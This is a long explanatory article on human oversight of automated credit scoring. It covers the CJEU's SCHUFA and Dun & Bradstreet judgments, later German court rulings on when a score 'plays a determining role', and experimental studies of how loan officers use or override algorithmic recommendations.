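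The official criteria support this conclusion. California requires the reviewer to analyse any other information relevant to the decision, which plainly includes the photographer's contract. The AEPD would want the analyst to be able to see contextual data that the automated result left out. When a summary is accurate and complete, a lender could fairly argue that reading it amounts to considering the documents behind it, but the photographer's summary is incomplete.

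The order of work also matters. If the model receives the credit score before it writes the summary, it may emphasize the facts that fit a low score. The analyst then has a score and a summary that seem to confirm each other, even though the score influenced the summary. The bank can reduce this risk by withholding the score from the model.

An analyst who can see only the summary gives the answer but doesn't control the information it is based on, so the bank has a weak claim that she decided the photographer's case. The claim is much stronger if she can easily open the whole file and the bank's records show that she does so when something is unclear. The bank could test this by giving her ten files whose summaries mention a fall in income but leave out the letter that explains it, and counting how often she opens the whole file.

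## Credit scores that largely determine the decision

The credit score in a loan file is also a summary. It reduces years of payment records to one number, and the analyst usually can't check it because the credit reference agency keeps the records and the formula. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the agency may in effect have decided the case before the analyst opens the file. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted a version of this argument in the SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

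### The refused loan behind the SCHUFA judgment

According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors behind the score and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

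OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The answer mattered because people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever makes an automated decision about them.

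The CJEU took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Article 22 covers decisions that significantly affect a person as well as those with legal effects (paragraph 44), and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure" (45). The court concluded that the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability (46). This reasoning is rather quick, because Article 22's requirement that a decision significantly affect someone does not imply that everything with a significant effect is a decision.

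The judges needed only one paragraph (47) to address the condition that the decision be solely automated. Everybody agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the score in its question as produced automatically. The judges examined SCHUFA's work here and did not ask what any bank employee had done.

To assess the effect on the applicant, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" (48). They did not investigate German lending themselves, and another court with different evidence could find otherwise.

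The judges then said that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 (61 to 63). OQ could have demanded an explanation of the automated logic only from the bank, which had bought a finished score and generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew but would have owed her no explanation, because on that reading it had made no decision.

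This is the best argument in the judgment because it starts from what the applicant needs. It shows only that somebody should explain the score, and lawmakers could also have achieved that by giving credit reference agencies a separate duty to explain it. But OQ had no such duty to rely on, so the judges had to either read "decision" broadly or leave a right that nobody could use.

### What the CJEU held and what it left open

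The court held in paragraph 50 that where a credit reference agency calculates a score and sends it to a bank, and that score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit", establishing the score is itself a decision under Article 22(1). The agency may then produce the score in this way only if one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies.

The judges did not hold that every credit score is a decision, forbid banks to use scores, or decide whether the bank's refusal of OQ's loan was itself solely automated. They raised that last possibility only as an assumption, to show that even then the bank could not have explained the score.

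They also set no test for the bank employee's own part, such as how long she must spend on a file or what authority she needs, but commentators often read one into the ruling. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, an analysis for the payments industry, advises lenders that don't want the score to play a determining role to demonstrate a holistic assessment in which it is only a supporting factor. It suggests that this may include documented human involvement.

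That is reasonable advice about evidence. An analyst who often lends to people with low scores helps to show that the score does not determine the result, but her presence alone does not show this. If she spends an hour on every file and still refuses everyone who scores below 90, the score is as decisive as it would be in software with a cut-off at 90.

The bank's refusal and SCHUFA's score therefore need separate answers:

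| How the bank refused the loan | Is the refusal solely automated? | Is the score an automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refused because the score was below the cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| Software refused because income was too low, although the score was good | Yes | No |
| An analyst studied the file and refused because of the low score, as the bank nearly always does | No | Yes |
| An analyst studied the bank statements and refused because the instalment was unaffordable | No | No |

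The third row matters most for lenders that rely on their staff. Even if an analyst with plenty of time and full authority refused the loan, the applicant still has rights against SCHUFA because no person produced the score. Whether the analyst was "meaningfully involved" would not settle SCHUFA's obligations to the applicant.

### Measuring closeness from the score

If the score is the decision, a court has to measure how close a person was to the score instead of to the bank's refusal. The clerk who upheld the disputed phone bill was several steps away from the refusal, but only one calculation away from the score. The adviser who reads out the refusal, and even the analyst who thinks about it, act after SCHUFA has made its decision. The analyst can grant the loan despite a low score, but she has no part in producing the score.

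This does not make the clerk a decision-maker, since she judged only a record. The people who designed the formula judged how likely groups of borrowers were to repay, but they did not look at this borrower. So SCHUFA's decision has no human decision-maker, which is why Article 22 applies to it.

SCHUFA could hardly fix this by hiring people to approve scores. An agency that supplied 100,000 scores a day would need more than 1,000 employees working eight-hour days to spend five minutes on each score, and it is unclear what they would contribute. They would have the same records the formula uses and would know less than the bank about the applicant's income. If an employee confirmed the computed score every time, the human involvement would clearly be fabricated.

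### How German courts divided over proof

The CJEU left national courts to establish whether a score had played a determining role. This was difficult for applicants, who had to prove what happened inside a bank without seeing its files. PayTechLaw describes how differently German courts treated these applicants.

Regional courts, which hear such cases first, tended to side with the applicants. In May 2024 the court in Leipzig decided that an abstract risk of determining influence was enough, and prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and forwarding the claimant's score. In March 2025 the court in Bamberg relied on letters from banks and on companies' commercial use of the score to infer that it played a determining role. The court accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal, barred SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by exclusively automated means,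 and awarded €1,000 in damages.

A month later the court in Bayreuth went further and presumed that SCHUFA's scores play a determining role, because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and companies pay for its scores. SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption but, in the court's view, failed to. The judges thought it highly unusual in automated mass business for a lender to approve someone after a negative SCHUFA result, though other factors might carry more weight in large loans. The claimant received €3,000 for several violations. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a court in Bremen also found for a man who complained that automatic scoring had put him at a disadvantage.

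The higher regional courts in Munich (February 2025) and Nuremberg (June 2025) were stricter. They required specific evidence that the score had determined the individual refusal, and dismissed the claims because the claimants had not supplied it. The Nuremberg court held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). According to the editors' headnote, a score is not a decision if the lender receives it as one criterion among several and keeps real discretion to depart from it.

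The two groups of courts disagreed less than their results suggest, since they had different evidence. The Bayreuth claimant showed specific loan refusals, some of which mentioned the score. Some of the claimants who lost apparently offered little beyond general statements about SCHUFA's power.

There was still disagreement about what a claimant has to prove, and neither side's reasoning is fully convincing. Paying for a score shows that a bank uses it, but not how much the score counts, because banks also pay for identity checks that seldom decide anything. The higher courts pointed out that German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and other factors too, but that requirement applies to *granting* a loan. A bank can refuse an applicant because of a low score without ever looking at their income.

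The Nuremberg headnote also refers to the lender's discretion, whereas the CJEU focused on lenders' practice of refusing applicants with low scores in almost all cases. A bank whose analysts may depart from the score, but do so for two applicants in 100, satisfies the headnote and also fits the CJEU's description of a determining score. Discretion is relevant, but a court should also consider how the bank's staff use it.

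### The Federal Court of Justice's presumption

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. A fifth had ended in a settlement, according to *SCHUFA-Score* (Bergmann, 2026). The plaintiffs in all four cases had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023 listing their scores, rating levels and the types of data used, and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. Regional courts dismissed their claims, but the higher regional court in Dresden partly upheld them and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more.

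The Federal Court overturned the Dresden judgments where they went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back, because the Dresden court had not properly examined whether there had been an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. According to the summary of the Federal Court's press release in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), SCHUFA has to explain a score to an applicant only if the score was decisive for something with considerable consequences, such as a company's refusal to enter into a contract.

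The applicant has to prove this, but the court made the proof easy. It is enough at first to show that:

- SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and
- the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract soon afterwards.

A court will then presume that the score was decisive, so the applicant does not have to show how much weight the company gave it. Hubrig (2026) calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. Rijo (2026) reported in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges named six appeal courts that had required too much proof.

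Lawyers and journalists disagreed about who had won. SCHUFA celebrated the result in a press release, and Nicolas's headline described the court's decision as favouring the data collectors. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, sees higher hurdles for consumers, while Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, thinks the rulings make proof considerably easier. Schebitz and Pfitzer are comparing the rulings with different earlier requirements. An applicant in Dresden could previously get an explanation without proving that any refusal depended on the score, and now has to show a refusal. An applicant in Nuremberg or Munich previously needed evidence from inside the bank, and now needs only two dates.

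Those two dates are very weak evidence that the score determined the refusal. A bank that checks every applicant's score receives one shortly before every refusal, including refusals it bases on income alone. Suppose it refuses 200 people in a month, 120 because of their scores and 80 because they earn too little. SCHUFA sent a score just before each refusal, so the presumption covers all 200 and is wrong about 80.

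The presumption is still a sensible rule, because the bank knows which group the applicant is in and she does not. If the presumption is wrong, SCHUFA has the extra work of explaining a score that made no difference. Without it, the other 120 get no explanation of the score that led the bank to refuse them a loan. SCHUFA can also rebut the presumption, for instance with a statement from the bank that the applicant's income was below the minimum, or by pointing to an excellent score. The case for the presumption is weaker when an applicant wants damages or a ban on scoring, because the four rulings concerned information and a mistake does more harm when money is at stake.

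The Federal Court uses closeness in time to settle which side has to produce evidence first. Closeness in time is a poor guide to who made a decision, but it suits this more modest purpose because anyone can prove it.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now find out how the score works only after it has harmed them. Someone who plans to apply for a home loan next year and wants to know what is lowering her score is not entitled to the deeper explanation. Hubrig thinks this reduces the right of access from a way for people to control their data to a way to limit damage afterwards.

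The criticism has some support in the GDPR, which requires meaningful information about automated decisions "at least in those cases". The phrase leaves room for wider disclosure but doesn't clearly give anyone a right to it. SCHUFA's new scoring model may help cautious borrowers more than litigation would. Bergmann reports that SCHUFA has used the model since March 2026 and that it uses 12 published criteria, such as payment defaults and the age of the oldest bank contract. According to Bergmann, an existing property loan earns up to 55 points. The old model is due to be phased out by the end of 2028.

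### When speed shows that nobody decided

The speed of a decision can also be evidence of whether a person took part in it. In a case about the credit reference agency KSV1870, which the Austrian data protection authority decided in 2025, an applicant received confirmation of an application and then a rejection within about a minute. No employee could have read the file in that time, so the speed is good evidence that software rejected the application. It is weaker evidence of the reason, because software would reject an applicant under 18 just as fast.

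A lender can break the rules on automated decisions even when applicants have good credit scores. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after the company's software refused credit cards to customers with good credit ratings and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked. Good ratings can hardly have determined the refusals. The company's own software made the decisions, and the company had a duty to explain them.

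Austria's Supreme Court has referred a case to the CJEU about payment by invoice, where a shop sends the goods before the customer pays. In such cases, how much the decision matters is harder to settle than who made it. A customer who is refused loses only a convenience if they can pay by card, but loses the purchase if they have no card or won't have the money until the end of the month. Sellers of "buy now, pay later" credit automatically check large numbers of small purchases, so they have an interest in whether such refusals count as significant.

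### What an applicant must be told

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the agency has to explain it. The CJEU addressed how much it has to explain in another judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The judges held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every computing step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarizes the ruling as requiring companies to disclose how a credit rating is produced and how individual factors influence it, and expects this to help applicants prove losses such as higher interest.

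A position paper in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbying documents, criticizes the judges for not specifying what information the explanation must contain. The judges did make one useful suggestion, that a company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

A small invented score shows what such an explanation looks like. Say an agency uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of repayment *p*, with

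*z* = 3 − 0.5 × (number of current loans) − 1.2 × (number of recorded defaults).

An applicant has two loans and one default. That makes *z* = 0.8 and *p* about 69%, and the bank wants at least 85%.

| Change in the applicant's data | *z* | Score | At least 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 69% | No |
| One loan fewer | 1.3 | 79% | No |
| Both loans repaid | 1.8 | 86% | Yes |
| Default removed | 2.0 | 88% | Yes |

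Most applicants would learn nothing from the formula. The table shows the applicant that she was refused the loan because of the recorded default alone, so she knows what to dispute if the entry is wrong. It also shows her that repaying only one of her loans won't be enough.

But neither company could have drawn up this table alone, because only the agency knows the weights and only the bank knows the 85%. The SCHUFA judgment gives the applicant a claim against the agency for its share of this information, but if the bank doesn't disclose its cut-off, she learns what lowered her score but not whether that changed the decision. She may be able to get the rest from the bank under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles her to an explanation of the lender's assessment.

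The letters in the Federal Court's cases fell well short of this. Pfitzer describes a letter that SCHUFA sent a man on 4 October 2023. His general score, called the base score, was 20.22%, and a table listed every score that SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous 12 months, with a risk rating for each type of data. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA did not explain in the letter why the figure was ten times higher one time than another.

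Some variation is normal, because SCHUFA calculates different scores for different industries. In an example from slides by Blasek (2025), a person with a base score of 99.62% scored 9,955 points for banks, 9,947 for cooperative banks and 9,988 for mail-order companies. But differences between industries can't by themselves explain a wide range of scores at a single bank. The man may have had new debts, or SCHUFA may have calculated scores for different products. He could not tell the reason from the letter, so he did not know whether there was an error to correct.

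The Federal Court decided that such letters are not enough if the applicant has a right to an explanation. It also rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy, a marked change from 2014, when it treated the weights in the score as trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

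How much detail SCHUFA must give is still open. Rijo reports that the court requires SCHUFA to explain how it weighs each type of data, while Nicolas and Bergmann both write that the Dresden court will decide how detailed the explanation must be. Both accounts can be correct if SCHUFA must say something about the weights and the Dresden court decides how precise it must be. The claimants may also reword their requests, which the Federal Court found too vague.

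OQ's own case ended on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after her complaint, when the Wiesbaden court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of her score, which had been 85.96%. If the score is read as a probability of repayment, about one in seven borrowers with that score would not repay, although it looks like a good mark to most people. A bank that earns €900 on a good loan and loses €6,000 on a bad one would lose about €69 per loan on average by lending to them. An applicant therefore needs to know how lenders interpret the score as well as how the agency calculated it.

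Seven years is too long for anybody who needs a loan, and OQ was not the only person to wait for years. In an Austrian case published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), a man asked an organisation for his data in April 2021. The data protection authority found in January 2022 that the organisation had violated his right of access by not giving him information about automated decisions. The Supreme Administrative Court did not rule until June 2026, and it awarded the organisation its costs.

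### A new legal basis for scoring

If a score is an automated decision, SCHUFA needs an exception that permits it. The contract exception fits badly, because the applicant wants a contract with the bank and has none with SCHUFA. That leaves explicit consent or a law that authorises scoring. Germany had a provision on scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because it regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation.

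German lawmakers responded by adding section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act. According to PayTechLaw, the section is meant to create a specific legal basis for calculating scores. Hubrig reports that it took effect on 20 November 2026. The CJEU had already ruled that such laws must contain safeguards, including a right to human intervention. They may not authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general rules, and they may not definitively prescribe how to balance the interests of companies and individuals.

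If section 37a meets these requirements, SCHUFA can lawfully produce scores that determine loan decisions. Whether a score plays that role will then matter less than it did in the cases from Leipzig and Bamberg, where the claimants wanted to stop the scoring. But it will still determine who can demand an explanation and a human review from SCHUFA.

PayTechLaw says that most German legal writers see no general rule making a bank's use of a score unlawful just because the agency calculated it unlawfully. A bank that knows of the breach is in a worse position, so PayTechLaw recommends that banks check where a score comes from and the legal basis for calculating it.

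### Is "draws strongly" too vague?

Lenders and credit reference agencies complain that they cannot tell in advance when a score plays a determining role. Another position paper in the Lobbyregister argues that German law and an industry code of conduct gave agencies, companies and consumers a high degree of legal certainty until recent judgments ended it.

Court decisions after 2023 support the complaint. Courts applying the same judgment to the same company disagreed for nearly three years. A bank designing its software in early 2025 could find one decision that treated an abstract risk as enough and another that required proof about the individual refusal. However, the earlier certainty rested partly on the belief that a credit reference agency makes no decisions, and because the CJEU rejected that belief, a clearer definition of "strongly" would not restore the certainty.

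A numerical threshold would be the obvious remedy, but it is hard to say what it should measure. Suppose the bank that refused 200 people, 120 of them because of their scores, had 125 applicants with low scores that month. It refused 96% of the applicants with low scores, which could count as "almost all cases", but only 60% of its refusals were due to the score. The bank would exceed a legal threshold of 90% on the first measure and fall well below it on the second.

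A bank could also arrange to stay below any threshold. If the law applied once a lender refused 95% of low-score applicants, this bank could lend €500 to two more of them and lower its refusal rate to 94.4%, while still refusing the other 118. If the threshold were based on the score's official weight, the bank could give the score 20 points out of 100 and everything else 80, truthfully say that the score counts for only a fifth, and require 75 points for approval. An applicant with 70 points for income and spending, which is well above average, would then fail with a score worth 0 points and pass with one worth 5.

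An open standard is harder to game in this way, because a court can look at how the bank treated applicants with low scores. But because the standard is vague, a lender can always describe the score as one factor among several, and the Nuremberg headnote shows that a court may accept that description. The Federal Court's presumption is the better answer to both problems, because it sets no threshold that a bank could stay just below, and a vague assurance that other factors also counted should not be enough to rebut it.

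Lenders could get most of the certainty they want by testing their own systems. A bank can take 1,000 applications that its software refused, replace each credit score with an average one, and rerun them with everything else unchanged. If the software now approves 640, then 640 of the refusals depended on the score, whatever its official weight. If it approves only 15, that would be good evidence that the score seldom matters, and the bank could give the result to SCHUFA for use in court. The test would also identify the applicants whose refusals depended on the score, which general statistics about the bank cannot do.

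The same test is much harder to run on an analyst, because if she gets a file again with a better score, she may remember the applicant and the original score. To measure how strongly people rely on a score, researchers have to give similar files with different scores to different people, or compare what loan officers did before and after they had access to scores.

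## What studies show about people who lend with a score in front of them

Economists and computer scientists have run several studies of whether people change the software's recommendations and whether doing so improves decisions. People do change the recommendations, often substantially. The changes tend to help when the person has information about the borrower that the software lacks, but can do harm when the person stands to earn a commission or wants to favour a particular group.

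Much of the evidence comes from business lending, where lenders often know more about a borrower than a bank knows about someone applying for a personal loan. It therefore only partly applies to a bank's traffic-light system.

### Loan committees in Colombia

The most direct test of how a score affects human judgement took place at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to very small businesses. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes how a loan officer visits the business and gathers facts, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then approves or rejects the loan. If the committee can't decide, it sends the officer back for more information or passes the file to a regional manager.

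Starting in November 2010, a random draw assigned 1,421 applications in eight branches to three groups. For the first group, the committee decided without a score. For the second, it saw the score before the discussion. For the third, it made a provisional decision knowing that the score would follow, then saw the score and could change the decision.

No committee reversed a provisional decision after seeing the score, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to a score as soon as they see it. But these committees had little reason to change their minds, because the score used only information that the loan officer had already collected. Officers had also screened out weak applicants, and without a score the committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided. An analyst who learns from a SCHUFA score about debts that nobody had mentioned has more reason to reconsider.

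The committees did reach decisions more often when they had the score. They left 11% of applications undecided without it, and the score cut that share by 4.6 percentage points. They also spent about 46 seconds longer on each file with the score, on top of an average of just under five minutes. In the group with provisional decisions, three quarters of the improvement came before anybody had seen the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting a score made people work harder with the information they already had.

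Whether the decisions got better is less certain. After 12 months, 9.5% of the loans in the group without scores were in default, against just under 9% in the other two, a difference that could easily be chance. By the third month the committees also seemed to have learned to guess the score, which made the groups harder to compare. Paravisini and Schoar therefore compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores, but this difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

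### Suppliers who could move a slider

BancaMia's committees had a score but no recommended decision. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 lenders who had both. These lenders were suppliers that let other businesses pay for goods after delivery, an arrangement called trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each business customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. Together they had nearly 500,000 customers.

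At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation, as before.

Even without the slider, the credit suppliers gave differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, although about a quarter of the loans matched it almost exactly. The slider widened the departures by 18% relative to the control group. The experiment therefore compares lenders with more freedom to lenders with less, and doesn't show how the software would have done without people.

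The extra freedom seems to have helped. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, so they mostly used it to back customers whom the software had underrated. This is the best experimental support for the claim that people give credit to borrowers whom software underrates.

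The improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for companies listed on a stock exchange or for private companies with social media accounts. When several suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records, but their total orders grew 68% more than the control group's. They may have knowingly given shaky customers more credit to win big orders, which is a poor credit decision but possibly a good business decision.

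Two months is a short time to judge credit, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. When several suppliers adjusted the same customer's limit in the same month, their adjustments varied by more than three times the average adjustment. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that each supplier had its own private information. Some suppliers may instead have been guessing, but payment would not have improved if they all had been.

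### What soft information adds

Lenders call facts that do not fit the form "soft information". The man with the severance payment and a pension ten months away is an example from consumer lending. In trade credit, it may be just a message from a customer, such as the one who wrote to a supplier, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". Costello and colleagues found that suppliers who departed far from the model on a customer were more likely to have recorded a comment about that customer in the previous year, which suggests that they were acting on something they had learned.

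*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this with evidence from a Chinese lender, where officers decided on small-business loans after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used more soft information, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or news that the owner's family would help, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

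The LendingClub study described earlier supports the same conclusion for consumer lending, although there the staff's checks, which can turn up unfavorable information about an applicant, led to higher interest rates.

In an older study, Wang (2014) examined what loan officers working with credit scores add beyond the hard data alone. The officers saw the whole file, including references, notes and even photographs. In a summary for American Banker, Wang drew the broad conclusion that they were valuable despite their biases and that "underwriting is one area where men can still beat machines". That was reasonable for the officers he studied, but the car loan experiment described below shows that it no longer holds in general.

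The advantage that soft information gives people is also likely to shrink. BancaMia's score already included the officer's impression of how well organised a business was, because a form had a field for it. Costello and colleagues think the Credit2B results reflect the same process, with software using sources it previously couldn't. A language model that can read letters and officers' notes could use more of this information, but not facts that nobody has written down.

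None of these studies measures how many consumers a bank's analysts approve against the software's advice. A bank could find part of the answer by tracking those loans. With the profit and loss per loan assumed earlier, they are profitable overall as long as no more than 13% of the borrowers default. The default rate doesn't show how many other applicants the analysts should have approved.

### Car loans decided by people and by a machine

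The largest experiment found that people did worse than the software. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) used data from an American company that finances car purchases, mostly for borrowers with poor credit. In 2013 the company introduced a system that could do everything done by its underwriters, the employees who judge the risk of a loan and set its price. It kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application to a person or the machine.

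According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, the company randomly assigned about two million applications this way, which resulted in about 140,000 loans. The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1% of the money invested, against 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. About 21.9% of the machine's loans defaulted, compared with 23.5% of the underwriters'.

Part of the extra profit came from the machine charging borrowers 0.44 percentage points more interest, which borrowers would not consider a better decision. The lower default rate is stronger evidence that the machine made better decisions, because higher interest would normally make default more likely.

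*Human vs. Machine* (2020), a preliminary version of the paper, explains that the underwriters consulted credit scores, along with income, employment and past bankruptcies. But they received no advice from the software. The experiment therefore shows what happened when software replaced people, not what underwriters might have added by checking its answers. Jansen and colleagues also had no data on rejected applications, so they could not tell whether the underwriters or the software had turned away more people who would have repaid.

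#### Hard cases

The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This raises doubts about traffic-light lending, which leaves the easy cases to software and sends the difficult ones to a person.

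This is less awkward than it looks, because Jansen and colleagues call a loan "complex" if the recorded data make default hard to predict. A borrower with a past bankruptcy, a low score and heavy debts may be complex in this sense even though everything relevant is in the file. Software should be good at weighing many such facts. The man with the severance payment was a different kind of hard case, because the decisive fact was missing from the software's data.

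#### A rule that underwriters learned to use

Some of the underwriters' poor results came from their incentives. The company required an exception and charged a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, for example $15,000 for a car worth $12,000. Just below that limit, an underwriter could offer a high-risk borrower a competitive rate without breaking any rule.

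Underwriters had a reason to want this, because car dealers send each application to several lenders and pick the best bid, and *Human vs. Machine* states that the underwriters earned a monthly commission. Their loans did cluster at the limit, and those borrowers were riskier than usual. After 36 months, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

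An underwriter who decided to lend $14,990 on that car may have felt it was good judgement, and the pattern shows up only across thousands of loans. The commission made the underwriters too generous, whereas the penalty for defaults made the invented analyst too cautious.

#### When the economy changes

Software's advantage over people may depend on stable conditions. Khoei, of the University of Kentucky, compared consumer borrowers just above and just below certain credit score thresholds at the same lender. Software decided most loans above a threshold, and people decided more of those below it. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the software's loans performed better, as Jansen and colleagues would predict. Afterwards, the loans people decided performed better.

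A plausible reason is that a model fitted to old loans bases its predictions on how borrowers used to behave, while an employee who reads the news knows that restaurants have closed. This design is weaker than random assignment, because something else may have changed at the thresholds during the pandemic. Still, the finding gives lenders a reason to keep some people who can decide loans, even if software outperforms them in most years.

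### Following advice too often or too rarely

Automation bias is hard to measure because following a mistaken recommendation is not always a mistake in reasoning. Suppose an analyst would judge 70 out of 100 files correctly on her own, and the software gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the files divide like this:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst right on her own** | 56 | 14 |
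| **Analyst wrong on her own** | 24 | 6 |

If the loan officer always follows the software, she gives up 14 correct answers but corrects 24 mistakes, so her total rises from 70 to 80. Each of the 14 lost answers looks like automation bias. If she tossed a coin whenever she and the software disagreed, she would average 75, and if she followed the software only when it was right, she would get 94. The bias lies in following the software when the file contains good evidence against it, so researchers have to look at more than how often people agree with the software.

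Studies often have each person decide twice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants see eleven facts about a loan applicant, such as income and loan amount, and first judge without help whether the applicant is creditworthy. They then get an AI system's advice and can revise their answer. Researchers can therefore distinguish people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the software, which they could not do from a bank's override rate.

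In one of the larger experiments with professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each banker chose between loan applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had earlier received real loans equivalent to €4.30 each, which tripled in value, and had decided how much to send back to the lender. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned.

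About two thirds of the professionals saw an AI system's grades for both applicants and how each characteristic had affected those grades. They made little use of this information. Even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system, and on average those with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

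Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and report no automation bias. Low stakes may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. The participants came from survey panels, each loan was worth a few euros, and nobody's career depended on the answer. A bank employee who has to justify every override to a manager might follow the software far more often. The experiment shows that professionals do not defer to software automatically, but it is a poor guide to how often they defer at work.

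ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, on loan officers who worked with AI recommendations. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically. In some cases, disagreeing with the software led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. This doesn't mean a bank should aim for as much disagreement as possible. The invented analyst gains by disagreeing on the right 14 files, but every further disagreement lowers her score towards the 70 she would have got alone.

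### How prejudice shows up in the decisions

Biased people and biased software can each make the other less fair, and the Joint Research Centre tested both effects. One version of its AI system ignored gender and nationality. The other, which Gaudeul and colleagues call generic, used them and favoured men and, to a smaller extent, Germans. The participants knew which version they had.

Without advice, the professionals favoured women and German applicants. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured German applicants. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the two systems equally often, although Gaudeul and colleagues had warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

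AI advice pushed single choices only slightly, but it pushed them in the same direction, and over thousands of choices this was enough to turn a preference for women into discrimination against them. A summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) said that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which is true of single choices but misleading about the overall result. A bank that reviewed any one of these decisions could find that the professional had made up her own mind.

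The participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with and without AI advice. People who said beforehand that they preferred German applicants tended to choose them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Gaudeul and colleagues combine lending and hiring in these results, so bankers alone may have been more or less biased than the figures suggest.

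American experiments found a similar problem. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited members of the public online to decide either on loans or on whether to release defendants before trial, with the help of an algorithm's risk estimates. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a conference talk on this work, reports that participants who saw such estimates showed additional bias and became more risk-averse. It does not report how much of either effect arose in lending.

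In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which covered only defendants, participants were 36.4% more likely to raise the risk above the algorithm's estimate when the defendant was black, and 21.5% less likely to lower it. Counting overrides would not have revealed this prejudice, because the difference was in whether participants raised or lowered the estimate.

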